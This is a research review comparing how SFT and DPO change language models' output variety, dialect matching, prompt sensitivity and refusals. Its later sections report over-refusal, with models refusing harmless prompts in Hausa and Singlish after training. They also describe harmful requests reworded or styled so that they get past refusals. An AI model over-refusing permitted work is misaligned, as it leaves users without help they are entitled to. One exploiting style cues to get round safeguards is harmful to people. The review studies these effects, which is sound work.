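Turning off the Think models' written reasoning did not restore variety, so reasoning before answering does not fully explain why their answers were similar. Karouzos and colleagues also checked how much of the loss in variety remained when they compared only correct answers. On HumanEval, a coding test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so training had mostly removed errors. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, 83% remained, so training had mostly narrowed the range of acceptable answers.

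Developers can keep nearly all the variety with RL-Zero, but its models solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for the finished Think model. The Think and Instruct models' stories were much less varied than the base model's, but judges preferred them more than 97% of the time.

Variety of wording often changed in the opposite direction to variety of meaning. When the Instruct model summarised news, DPO cut the variety of meaning from 0.223 to 0.075 but raised the variety of wording from 0.43 to 0.53. If DPO simply tied a model to particular phrases, both should have fallen, as they did in the Llama experiment. However, the wording score also counts variety within each summary, so the higher score doesn't show that the model expressed one meaning in several styles.

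Results from other model families also suggest that the effect of each stage depends on the training recipe. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from three stages of Zephyr and grouped answers that shared many words. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.28 in the base model to 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO, so the two stages contributed about equally. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) studied story writing with Olmo 2 and found that the stage with the largest narrowing effect differed by recipe and model size.

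### Variety of style

Measures of meaning and word overlap can't show directly whether a model's writing has converged on one style. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a model that represents style separately from content. They had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue human stories from their openings. For stories from *The New Yorker*, they compared how much style varied between continuations with how much it varied between the human originals.

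The base model's style varied 6.03 times as much as the human writers' did. The ratio fell to 0.84 after SFT, 0.49 after DPO and 0.52 after reinforcement learning. Most of the drop came with SFT, although the base model also received its prompts in a different format. The format stayed the same from SFT to DPO, and the variation still fell by more than 40%.

DPO moved the model's continuations further from the magazine's style. On a measure of distance between two sets of styles, their distance from the human continuations rose from 0.41 after SFT to 0.53 after DPO. Li and colleagues also used stories from a public website and from writing workshops. The greatest distance between any two of the three human collections was 0.61, but for the final model's continuations it was 0.01, so the final model wrote in nearly the same style whatever the style of the opening. Li and colleagues gave this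 comparison only for people and the final model, so it can't show how much of the convergence came from DPO.

Ordinary requests show a similar trend. For *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 287 requests in several varieties of English, including formal and informal standard English. They measured how much a model's replies changed with the user's style, as a fraction of how much the requests changed. A score of 1 means the replies changed as much as the requests did, and 0 means the replies didn't change. They did not count phrases that the model copied from a request.

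The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2's score for matching British spelling fell from 0.171 in the base model to 0.120 after SFT and 0.058 after DPO. Its score for matching informal English fell from 0.413 in the base model to 0.009 after DPO. DPO reduced matching of informal English in all ten families of open models, and of British spelling in nine. The models still responded to formality. OLMo 2 scored 0.141 for formal requests after DPO, so it had mainly stopped becoming informal when users did.

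The models could still write in other varieties. When Kou and colleagues asked for a reply in African American English, this OLMo 2 model used the dialect's features at 57% of the rate in real texts, compared with 1% in its ordinary replies. DPO can also shift a model's default towards a dialect, as it did in the DiaLLM runs with dialect answers.

### Why uniform answers are not style invariance

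A model that replies to everyone in the same style can look style-invariant even if the content of its replies depends on how people write. For example, it could answer both formal and slang questions in standard English but get a fact wrong only when the question is in slang.

Low variety does not show invariance either, because variety is measured across several answers to one prompt, and invariance across answers to different versions of the prompt. Suppose a model always names Canberra when asked in plain English for the capital of Australia, and always names Sydney when asked in slang. Its answers to each prompt have no variety, but they depend entirely on style. Another model might give varied answers that style does not affect, naming Canberra 80% of the time and Sydney 20% of the time whichever way the user asks.

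Narrowing can make a model more or less sensitive to style, depending on whether the model already favoured the right answer in both styles. Suppose the log odds of the right answer are 0.5 in plain English and −0.5 in slang, which gives accuracies of 62% and 38%. If training makes the model more decisive by tripling both numbers, the accuracies become 82% and 18%, and the gap grows from 24 points to 64. But if the log odds start at 2 and 1, tripling them shrinks the gap from 15 points to about 4.

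Kou and colleagues also found that training can treat users differently even when the replies end up looking the same. They took two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety (y_v) and one in standard English (y_s), and measured how a training stage changed the model's preference between them. They did this for a request in the user's variety (x_v) and for the same request in standard English (x_s):

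$$\mathrm{MB}=\big[\hat r(x_v,y_v)-\hat r(x_v,y_s)\big]-\big[\hat r(x_s,y_v)-\hat r(x_s,y_s)\big]$$

Here r̂ is the log of the ratio of a reply's probability after the stage to its probability before it, averaged over the reply's tokens. If DPO lowers the dialect reply's log-probability relative to the standard reply's by 0.05 per token when the user writes in dialect, and by 0.03 when the user writes in standard English, the result is −0.05 − (−0.03) = −0.02. A result of zero means the stage changed the preference between the two replies equally for both users.

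In nine of the ten families, DPO discouraged matching replies more for people who write in African American English than for people who write standard English. After adjusting for length and how likely each reply already was, Kou and colleagues found that DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten families.

This evidence is limited because Kou and colleagues chose the adjusted comparison after planning the study, and their original analysis found a clear effect in only two families. The British and Australian cues are spellings, while those for African American English are mostly grammatical, so the difference may come from the type of feature rather than the social standing of the variety. SFT showed a similar preference, so the bias is not unique to DPO.

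Kou and colleagues then tried to teach the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to match its users' dialect. They added DPO pairs in which the chosen answer was in African American English or Singlish and the rejected one was the same answer in standard English. Adding up to 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect on dialect features outside the training pairs. Adding 60,000, a third of the data, raised matching by 0.043 on average, but the model also started using dialect with people who wrote in standard English.

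A more balanced set of pairs worked better. Some taught the model to match a user's dialect, some penalised exaggerated dialect, and others favoured standard English when the user wrote in it. Matching rose by 0.173, with no detectable increase in dialect for users of standard English. But the model still used some dialect when users explicitly asked for standard English, and the same method raised matching by only 0.017 in the larger Qwen3-8B.

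## Reworded and reformatted prompts before and after DPO

A model that answers everyone in the same style can still change its answer when a user rewords a request. Very few studies have tested directly whether DPO makes this worse, by rewording, misspelling or reformatting prompts and comparing how much the answers change after SFT and after DPO. The closest published comparison seems to be the small Stanford study described earlier, in which standard DPO widened the gap between ordinary and altered questions by 4 points in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Larger studies measure sensitivity only after SFT, compare base models with finished ones, or change more than the wording.

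### How POSIX measures prompt sensitivity

Accuracy is a crude measure of prompt sensitivity. One model may give the same wrong answer to every version of a question, and another may give a different wrong answer each time. Both score zero, but only the second is sensitive to wording.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index that doesn't depend on which answers are right. It starts with N versions of a prompt that share the same intent, x₁ to x_N, and the answer the model gives to each, y₁ to y_N. It then measures how much the probability of each answer changes when another version replaces the prompt that produced it:

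$$\psi=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\big|\log P(y_j|x_i)-\log P(y_j|x_j)\big|}{L_j}$$

L_j is the number of tokens in answer y_j, so long answers don't count for more than short ones. POSIX is the average of ψ over all prompts in a dataset. It is zero if rewording never changes the probability of an answer.

Suppose a prompt has two versions, one spelt correctly and one with a typo. The model's answer to the first has 10 tokens and a log probability of −5, which falls to −8 when the prompt has the typo, a change of 0.3 per token. Its answer to the second has 20 tokens and a log probability of −12, which falls to −16 when the prompt is spelt correctly, a change of 0.2 per token. Dividing the sum of these changes, 0.5, by N(N − 1) = 2 gives 0.25. A typical token's probability therefore changes by a factor of about 1.3 when the prompt changes.

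POSIX measures the probability of exact wording, so harmless changes in wording also raise it. For example, it rises if a model starts its reply with "Sure" after one version of a prompt and "Certainly" after another, even when the rest of the reply means the same. DPO often narrows the range of a model's answers. If the model settles on a different fixed phrasing for each version of a prompt, POSIX could rise without any change in the model's comprehension of the prompts.

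Even ideal DPO would change the index. For one answer y and two versions of a prompt, the closed-form solution gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y|x_1)}{\pi^{*}(y|x_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x_2)}+\frac{r(x_1,y)-r(x_2,y)}{\beta}-\log\frac{Z(x_1)}{Z(x_2)}$$

If the reward depends only on meaning, the middle term is zero, but the last term remains whenever the reference model is more likely to answer one version well. In the earlier example, ideal DPO raised the chance of a right answer from 20% to 40% for the question in standard English and from 10% to 23% for the same question in dialect. The log ratio fell from 0.69 to 0.56 for the right answer and rose in magnitude from 0.12 to 0.25 for the wrong one. POSIX could therefore rise or fall depending on which answers the model gives, even though the reward is the same for both versions.

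### Base models and finished models

Chatterjee and colleagues made 60 versions of each prompt. Twenty had spelling errors in one to eight tokens, 20 had a different layout, and 20 were paraphrases by GPT-3.5. They tested four base models and their instruction-tuned versions on open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset and on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each cell gives POSIX for the base model, then for the tuned version.

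| Task | Model | Spelling errors | Layout | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Llama 2 7B | 0.146 → 0.246 | 0.202 → 0.164 | 0.252 → 0.660 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 0.123 → 0.184 | 0.150 → 0.150 | 0.249 → 0.413 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.180 → 0.195 | 0.217 → 0.124 | 0.242 → 0.296 |
| | OLMo 7B | 0.355 → 0.646 | 0.369 → 0.192 | 0.281 → 0.633 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 2 7B | 0.083 → 0.082 | 1.120 → 0.809 | 0.160 → 0.135 |
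| | Llama 3 8B | 0.086 → 0.087 | 1.106 → 1.048 | 0.110 → 0.134 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.065 → 0.105 | 1.222 → 1.464 | 0.108 → 0.126 |
| | OLMo 7B | 0.197 → 0.527 | 1.672 → 1.499 | 0.189 → 0.831 |

On open-ended requests, all four tuned models were more sensitive than their base models to spelling errors and paraphrases, but none was more sensitive to layout. A single score for "prompt sensitivity" would not show this difference. Sensitivity also varied widely from prompt to prompt. For the tuned Llama 2 model, the paraphrase figure of 0.660 had a standard deviation of 0.33.

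These comparisons combine the effects of SFT and preference tuning. To separate them, Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 and Mistral base models on FLAN, a large collection of instruction tasks, without preference tuning. On paraphrased open-ended requests, Llama 2 scored 0.267 after FLAN, close to the base model's 0.252 and far below the chat model's 0.660. With spelling errors, the FLAN-tuned model scored higher than the chat model, at 0.317 compared with 0.246.

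The paraphrase result could mean that preference tuning made Llama 2 more sensitive to wording, but the chat model also had different SFT data, and its preference stage used RLHF, not DPO.

### What the SFT loss changes

In a later study, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, asked whether the usual SFT loss is partly to blame. That loss trains a model to predict the tokens of the answer but gives the tokens of the prompt no weight. They replaced it with a loss that has two adjustable weights, λ_p for the prompt tokens p and λ_r for the answer tokens a:

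$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WIT}}=-\frac{1}{T}\Big(\lambda_p\sum_{j}\log P(p_j\,|\,p_{<j})+\lambda_r\sum_{j}\log P(a_j\,|\,p,a_{<j})\Big)$$

T is the number of tokens with a non-zero weight, and the sums run over the whole dataset. Ordinary SFT sets λ_p to 0 and λ_r to 1. If λ_p is 0.2 and λ_r is 0.6, a 100-token prompt has the same influence as 20 full-weight tokens, and a 50-token answer has the same influence as 30.

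They trained 525 models with different loss weights, using five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three SFT datasets of about 1,000 to 150,000 examples. For each of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, they compared the models' POSIX scores on versions of 5,000 Alpaca prompts. The ordinary loss gave the lowest sensitivity in only one combination. It often left a model more sensitive than its base model, as with Llama 3 8B on all three datasets. Lower weights on the answer tokens consistently reduced sensitivity.

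A possible reason is that a model trained heavily on answers memorises patterns in them. The researchers also found that ordinary SFT made the prompts less probable under the model, which they suspect harms its understanding of instructions. A simpler possible explanation is that when λ_p is zero, lowering λ_r only scales down the loss, which makes every update smaller with some optimisers. The model then changes less during training, so it may stay closer to the base model's sensitivity.

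Chatterjee and colleagues then ran DPO on all 525 models, using UltraFeedback, but they reported only benchmark scores for the resulting models. Their POSIX figures are all from after SFT but before DPO. With the weights that scored best after DPO for each combination, the average score was about 8% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary SFT followed by DPO. The gain was 2.4% with the weights that had scored best before DPO, which is a fairer comparison because the weights aren't chosen using the scores being compared. DPO's loss also uses only the probabilities of answer tokens, so the same worry about neglected prompts could apply to it, but these experiments don't test that.

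Better benchmark scores can't replace a sensitivity test. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests by purpose. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on clean text, but typos reduced its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they reduced that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost 1.3 points. The test used 500 requests and one random set of typos, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

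Other evidence on SFT is also mixed. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier research that standard instruction tuning raises average scores but leaves prompt sensitivity largely intact. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) points out that low sensitivity in a finished model doesn't show what fine-tuning contributed, and tests the same models before and after SFT on a fixed set of paraphrased instructions, which is the kind of test DPO also needs.

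### Changing the tone of a question

The most detailed comparison across checkpoints is in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026), which tested changes in the user's tone. Parikh asked models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and allowed only yes or no as an answer. The neutral question was "Is Luna the better choice?" Other versions ended in "right?" or "maybe?", or began by stating that the user had settled on Luna. Parikh tested both options for each decision so that a model's preference for one option would cancel out.

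Three of the model families have public checkpoints after both SFT and DPO. Parikh sampled 16 answers to each version of a question at every checkpoint. The table shows differences in how often the model agreed, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Stage | "Right?" minus neutral | Stated choice minus neutral | "Maybe?" minus "right?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | SFT | +8 (2 to 14) | +19 (10 to 28) | +7 (2 to 12) |
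| | DPO | +16 (9 to 22) | +42 (28 to 56) | +18 (10 to 26) |
| OLMo 3 7B | SFT | −3 (−11 to 5) | +13 (6 to 21) | +10 (3 to 17) |
| | DPO | +3 (−4 to 11) | +18 (10 to 26) | +7 (0 to 14) |
| Tülu 3 8B | SFT | +12 (6 to 19) | +20 (15 to 26) | +13 (7 to 19) |
| | DPO | +2 (−6 to 11) | +24 (16 to 32) | +30 (22 to 38) |

After DPO, a stated choice influenced all three models more, though the increase was large only in the biggest. The difference between "maybe?" and "right?" more than doubled in two models and shrank slightly in the third. Adding "right?" had a larger effect in OLMo 3.1 32B after DPO and a smaller one in Tülu 3. In OLMo 3 7B, it slightly lowered agreement before DPO and slightly raised it afterwards. DPO therefore had no consistent effect on sensitivity to tone.

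Most of these changes are also uncertain. The SFT and DPO intervals overlap for every result except the "maybe?" result for Tülu 3. The intervals were calculated separately for each checkpoint. Both checkpoints answered the same 20 questions, so a direct estimate of the change might be more precise.

SFT had already created much of the difference between "maybe?" and "right?". None of the three base models showed a clear difference, but all three did after SFT. However, the base models received the questions in a different format, so comparing them with the SFT models is less reliable than comparing the SFT and DPO models.

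The test also changes more than style. "I've settled on Luna" gives the model new information about the user, and "right?" hints at the same thing. As Parikh notes, a model could take "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" as asking whether Luna might be better, and reasonably say yes for both names. Even a model completely unaffected by style could respond differently to these versions. The questions have no right answers, so the results can't show whether rewording made a model less accurate.

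### Splitting the same text into different tokens

*Broken Tokens?* (2025) keeps the text of each prompt the same and changes only its tokenisation. It splits the text into single-character tokens, so a common word such as "cat", normally one token, becomes three. The model then receives a sequence unlike almost anything in its training data.

The experiment covers OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 as base models, after SFT, after DPO and in their final form. The base models couldn't write coherent answers to these prompts. All the later checkpoints did better on spelling, grammar and chat quality. Much of the improvement came from SFT alone, and DPO evidently did not undo it. This counts against a simple version of the view that DPO ties a model to exact tokens, though that view mainly concerns the tokens of answers, and the experiment changed only the tokens of prompts.

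DPO also made little difference in a test of how well models use information given earlier in a prompt. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 7B failed to recall the information in 194 of 400 cases as a base model, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 at the end of training. The paper warns that comparing public checkpoints can't isolate the effect of one training objective, because the data change too.

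### What the public checkpoints would allow

No published study appears to measure POSIX, or accuracy on paraphrased and misspelt prompts, at both the SFT and DPO checkpoints of a model such as Tülu 3, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 or Zephyr. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) notes that few open models have checkpoints at each stage after pretraining, but enough do to run this test. OLMo 2 has them at 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 has them for both its Think and Instruct models. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the DPO stage used about 200,000 preference pairs for Think and about 260,000 for Instruct.

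The test would take little compute. With an original prompt and 20 variants, POSIX needs 441 probabilities for each prompt, or about 220,000 per checkpoint for 500 prompts. Researchers could give both checkpoints the same chat format and calculate the change in sensitivity for each prompt. They should also score a fixed set of answers that neither checkpoint generated. Otherwise, a rise in POSIX might only mean that DPO had changed which answers the model gives. For questions with known answers, they could count how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

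Such a test would show the effect of one DPO stage in one training recipe. To find out whether the DPO objective caused that effect, researchers would need to train two copies of the SFT checkpoint for the same number of steps, one with DPO and one with more SFT on only the chosen answers.

### When DPO changes the answer's format

A large change after DPO can also come from a new answering habit, as happened with two models adapted for Cantonese. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters on Cantonese and other text. They then added to each the difference between the official chat model's weights and the base model's, and trained the merged checkpoints with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

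The benchmark prompt asked for only the letter of the chosen option, and the last column shows how often the model complied. Cheng and colleagues give one compliance figure per stage, without specifying the model size, and give none after reinforcement learning.

| Checkpoint | Average score, 8B | Average score, 30B | Letter-only answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 69.51 | 74.36 | 99% |
| After SFT | 48.99 | 61.90 | 70% |
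| After DPO | 59.18 | 64.17 | 10% |
| After reinforcement learning | 62.80 | 73.16 | not given |

DPO raised the average scores, but both models still scored lower than before SFT. They also gave letter-only answers much less often. The models could therefore choose the right option more often without following the instruction about how to present it.

The benchmark score depends on at least three things: whether the model picks the right option, finishes its answer, and gives the letter in a form the scoring program can find. DPO changed all three. After SFT, the 30-billion-parameter model often got stuck repeating itself, and 24.9% of its answers reached the length limit. DPO cut this to 12.5%, and Cheng and colleagues attribute the model's gain to this reduction. In the smaller model, DPO restored the written reasoning that SFT had mostly removed.

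Changing the format had the opposite effect. On 84 questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's score fell from 89.29% to 77.38%, and 29 of its answers didn't start with a letter. A score of 77.38% means 65 correct answers, but only 55 answers started with a letter, so the scoring program must have marked at least ten of the others correct. Cheng and colleagues say the published scores are too low by an unknown amount, so it is unclear how many correct answers the program missed.

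Cheng and colleagues trace the new habit to their preference pairs. The SFT model wrote four answers to each prompt, two of them under instructions to be extremely detailed. A judge model generally rated the detailed answers lower, but the selection rule required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one and did not reward following instructions. This is a plausible cause, but they trained each model only once and did not repeat DPO without the length rule. Compliance had also already fallen by 29 points during SFT.

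The prompt stayed the same at every stage, so the case is not evidence that DPO made the model more sensitive to rewording. It does show how a format test can mislead. If a researcher compared two layouts of the same question and only one led the model to start its answer with a letter, the scores would differ even if the model chose the same option both times. The researcher could check whether the choice had changed by reading the full answers or comparing the probabilities of the options.

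Researchers can also look for knowledge that a model has but doesn't use in its answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could tell the texts apart well, but the models could not do so in their answers, which on average got worse after the later training stages. In the two models with checkpoints for each stage, the change came during SFT. A similar test on the Cantonese models could show whether they still represented the right option when the answer's format hid it.

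Whether DPO harms or repairs a model's formatting depends on the preference pairs used. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, describes a DPO run designed to restore correct formats after the developers noticed that the models had problems following formatting instructions.

### The argument from representation geometry

Some researchers expect DPO to make models more fragile because of how it changes their internal representations. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* that SFT and DPO improve a model's fit to its training data but increase its "sensitivity to dataset idiosyncrasies". If so, DPO might well make a model react more to unfamiliar wording.

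They measured how many directions a model uses to represent text. They gave it many texts, took the representation of each text's last token, and calculated the share p_i of the total variation that lies along each independent direction i. A measure called RankMe summarises these shares:

$$\mathrm{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

RankMe is 2 if two directions each carry half of the variation, and about 1.4 if one carries 90% and the other 10%. In Tülu 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, RankMe rose during SFT and DPO and fell during reinforcement learning.

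The experiment on unfamiliar data used only SFT. Li and colleagues took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo 2 1B and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Checkpoints with more pretraining reached a lower loss on new examples from that dataset but a higher loss on AlpacaFarm, a different set of instructions. They also fine-tuned the checkpoints on AlpacaFarm and compared the two versions on AlpacaEval. With more pretraining, the Anthropic-HH version's win rate fell from 14% to 9%. They interpret this drop as a sign that the choice of SFT data mattered more as pretraining went on, though the AlpacaFarm version may just have improved faster.

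This experiment varied only the amount of pretraining. It suggests that a base model trained for longer is more sensitive to its SFT data, but not that SFT makes a model more sensitive than it was before. It did not include DPO. The claim about DPO rests on the rise in RankMe and on the similarity between DPO's loss and contrastive learning, which trains a network to separate matching examples from non-matching ones and also tends to increase the number of directions in use. Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational".

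A higher RankMe is not necessarily bad. Keeping only the ten strongest directions in OLMo 2 7B reduced its accuracy on a set of science questions from 97% to 15.5%, so its accuracy depended on many of the weaker ones. RankMe describes how widely a whole collection of texts spreads out, so it also doesn't measure style invariance. A model could spread different requests further apart while keeping two wordings of the same request close together. It would be more relevant to divide the average distance between two wordings of a request by the average distance between different requests, and compare the result after SFT and after DPO.

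## Refusals when a request is worded differently

Whether a model should refuse a request depends on what the user wants, and rewording the request does not change that. Refusal is therefore a useful test of style invariance.

A model can err by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which researchers call a false refusal. A model that refused everything would never make the first mistake, so a test has to count both. One way to do this is to subtract the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on harmful ones. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones in standard English, a difference of 90 points. If it refuses 99% and 40% in dialect, it looks slightly safer when only harmful requests are counted, but the difference has dropped to 59 points.

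Tests of false refusal often use harmless questions that share some wording with harmful requests, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" (Kim and Kim, 2026, *Refuse without Refusal*). Tests of rewording instead express the same request in different words. A model that reacts to particular words is likely to fail both kinds of test.

### The decision and its wording

Training on stock refusals can make a model refuse harmless requests that are worded like harmful ones. Kim and Kim used SFT to train Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, and varied only the answers in the safety examples. When each answer opened with a stock refusal and then gave reasons, the model answered 39% of the harmless requests of this kind in XSTest, a standard test. When they removed the stock sentence and kept the reasons, it answered 71%. The share of harmful requests it answered stayed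 at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

The wording of refusals can matter in DPO too. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources of chosen answers for safety pairs. Refusals written by people inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other skills, while refusals written by the SFT model did neither. The report attributes this to the low probability that the SFT model assigned to the human wording.

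A little algebra shows how the decision and its wording both enter the DPO loss. Write R for the event that the model refuses and A for the event that it answers. The probability of a particular refusal is the probability of refusing at all, multiplied by the probability of choosing those words given that it refuses. If the chosen answer y_w is a refusal and the rejected answer y_l is not, the margin between their implicit rewards is

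$$\beta\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(R|x)}{\mathrm{odds}_{\mathrm{ref}}(R|x)}+\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|R,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|R,x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|A,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|A,x)}\right)$$

The margin between the chosen and rejected answers is the sum of a term that depends only on the decision to refuse or comply and a term that depends only on the wording. If the chance of refusing rises from 50% to 90%, the odds rise ninefold, which adds 0.22 to the margin when beta is 0.1. Because the loss depends on the sum, a model can lower it by making better decisions even as its refusals become clumsier. It can also lower the loss by favouring the exact words of the chosen refusal without refusing more often. If both answers are refusals, the decision term cancels and only the wording term remains.

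### Six objectives compared

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of how DPO and SFT affect refusals. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on harmless tasks in maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using six training objectives with the same models, task data and optimiser settings. They then measured how often each model answered harmful requests altered in five standard ways to get past its refusals.

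With small training budgets of 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the six objectives gave similar results. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, vulnerability had risen faster in the models trained with SFT and DPO than in the others. The models trained with ORPO were the least vulnerable. The table gives the average percentage of altered harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered, across all training budgets.

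| Objective | Maths | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |

DPO and SFT never differ by more than 1 point, which is within the margin of error. These averages hide the growth in vulnerability at larger budgets, but they give no reason to think that DPO weakens refusals more than SFT does.

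The comparison provides less evidence about style invariance, because the altered requests were deliberate attacks rather than ordinary changes of dialect or register, and the table has no matching figures for the unaltered requests. Vennemeyer and colleagues also did not measure false refusals. The data differed slightly, because the DPO runs included unsafe answers as rejected examples. The DPO loss printed in the paper also leaves out the reference model, so if they trained with that formula, they tested a variant of DPO rather than the standard method.

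### When the pairs have nothing to do with safety

DPO can also reduce refusals as a side effect of training for helpfulness. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, taught a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to refuse harmful requests during SFT, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by an average of 32.2 percentage points. The fall was 11.7 points on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, but 51.9 points on the harmful prompts in XSTest, which its creators wrote as counterparts to harmless questions. This gap would fit with the remaining refusals depending on obvious cues in the wording. But the prompts in the two sets also request different things, so their content could be the cause.

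Pretraining affected how much the model lost. Lu and colleagues made another version whose last 500 million pretraining tokens were text about safety instead of general web text. The two versions refused about equally often after SFT, but the safety version lost only 24.0 points during DPO. Most of the protection disappeared when other text followed the safety text. The results support the view that earlier training matters, at least for lightly trained models. In a checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion tokens, the same safety text made a difference of only about half a point.

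Training methods other than DPO can also make a model refuse less often. When Lu and colleagues used GRPO to teach the web-text version some arithmetic, its refusal rate fell by 16.9 points.

### Style patterns in the training data

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) found that 32 of 36 released models answered harmful requests more often when the wording included a style pattern unrelated to the harmful intent.

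To see whether fine-tuning contributes to this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions, using a different style in each run. Every run weakened refusals somewhat. Refusals fell most for harmful requests in the same style as the training data, which suggests that the model had come to associate that style with harmless requests. Mixing in training instructions that had the style removed prevented much of the decline.

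The SafeStyle defence adds 50 safety examples to the fine-tuning data, rewritten to match the style of that data. In one test, Llama was fine-tuned on 10,000 harmless instructions in a single style. Without safety examples, the share of harmful requests it answered rose by 39 percentage points. The share rose by 17 points with safety examples in their original styles, and fell by 1.5 points with SafeStyle. Writing quality improved by almost the same amount in all three cases.

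SafeStyle puts harmful and harmless requests in the same style. Irpan and colleagues expected this kind of mixture to reduce false refusals after consistency training.

Xiao and colleagues tested SFT but not DPO in these experiments. The same association could form during DPO if the preferred helpful answers were consistently in one style and the safety pairs were in another, but that is an inference.

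### False refusals in Hausa

DPO seemed to correct over-cautious refusals in Hausa, a West African language. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT on translated safety data, then with DPO. They used either 3,000 human-corrected examples or those plus 7,000 uncorrected machine translations. Gemini judged the replies to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts.

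All five versions of the model, including the untuned one, refused every harmful prompt. They differed on the other scores, each between 0 and 1.

| Model | False refusals | Helpfulness | Language quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.096 | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 0.405 | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| SFT, then DPO, 3,000 examples | 0.110 | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
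| SFT, then DPO, 10,000 examples | 0.110 | 0.235 | 0.036 |

DPO cut false refusals to 0.110 with both datasets, but Gemini rated 94% to 95% of the resulting refusals low in language quality. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse fluently and DPO teaches it when to refuse. They point out that DPO rewards a model for preferring one answer over another and does not directly reward fluent Hausa, which fits the algebra above.

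However, the DPO models score almost the same as the untuned model on all three measures. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the untuned model's perfect record on harmful prompts to its weak Hausa. It often failed to engage with the prompt, and it couldn't write Hausa well enough to give a harmful answer. DPO may therefore have undone much of what SFT had taught, including fluency and excessive caution.

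The helpfulness scores add to this doubt. A helpful reply counts as 1, a partly helpful one as 0.5 and a refusal as 0. If the DPO models refused only 11% of harmless prompts and their other replies were at least partly helpful, the models should have scored at least 0.445, but they scored about 0.25. Either many replies were unhelpful but not counted as refusals, or the published figures contain an error.

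### False refusals in Singlish

DPO had the opposite effect on false refusals in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) trained SEA-Lion, an 8-billion-parameter model, on prompts built from Singaporean forum posts. They compared SFT, DPO and KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. The table gives refusal rates in per cent on 12,500 harmful and 12,500 harmless prompts, and the separation between the two.

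| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 0.2 | 9.1 |
| SFT | 98.5 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| DPO | 92.7 | 69.4 | 23.3 |
| KTO | 76.5 | 3.4 | 73.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.4 | 24.0 | 75.4 |
| SFT, then KTO | 99.6 | 1.0 | 98.6 |
| SFT, then KTO on harmful prompts only | 99.3 | 30.6 | 68.7 |

DPO alone made the model refuse more than two thirds of harmless prompts. Doing SFT first reduced these false refusals, but the model still made far more of them than it had after SFT alone.

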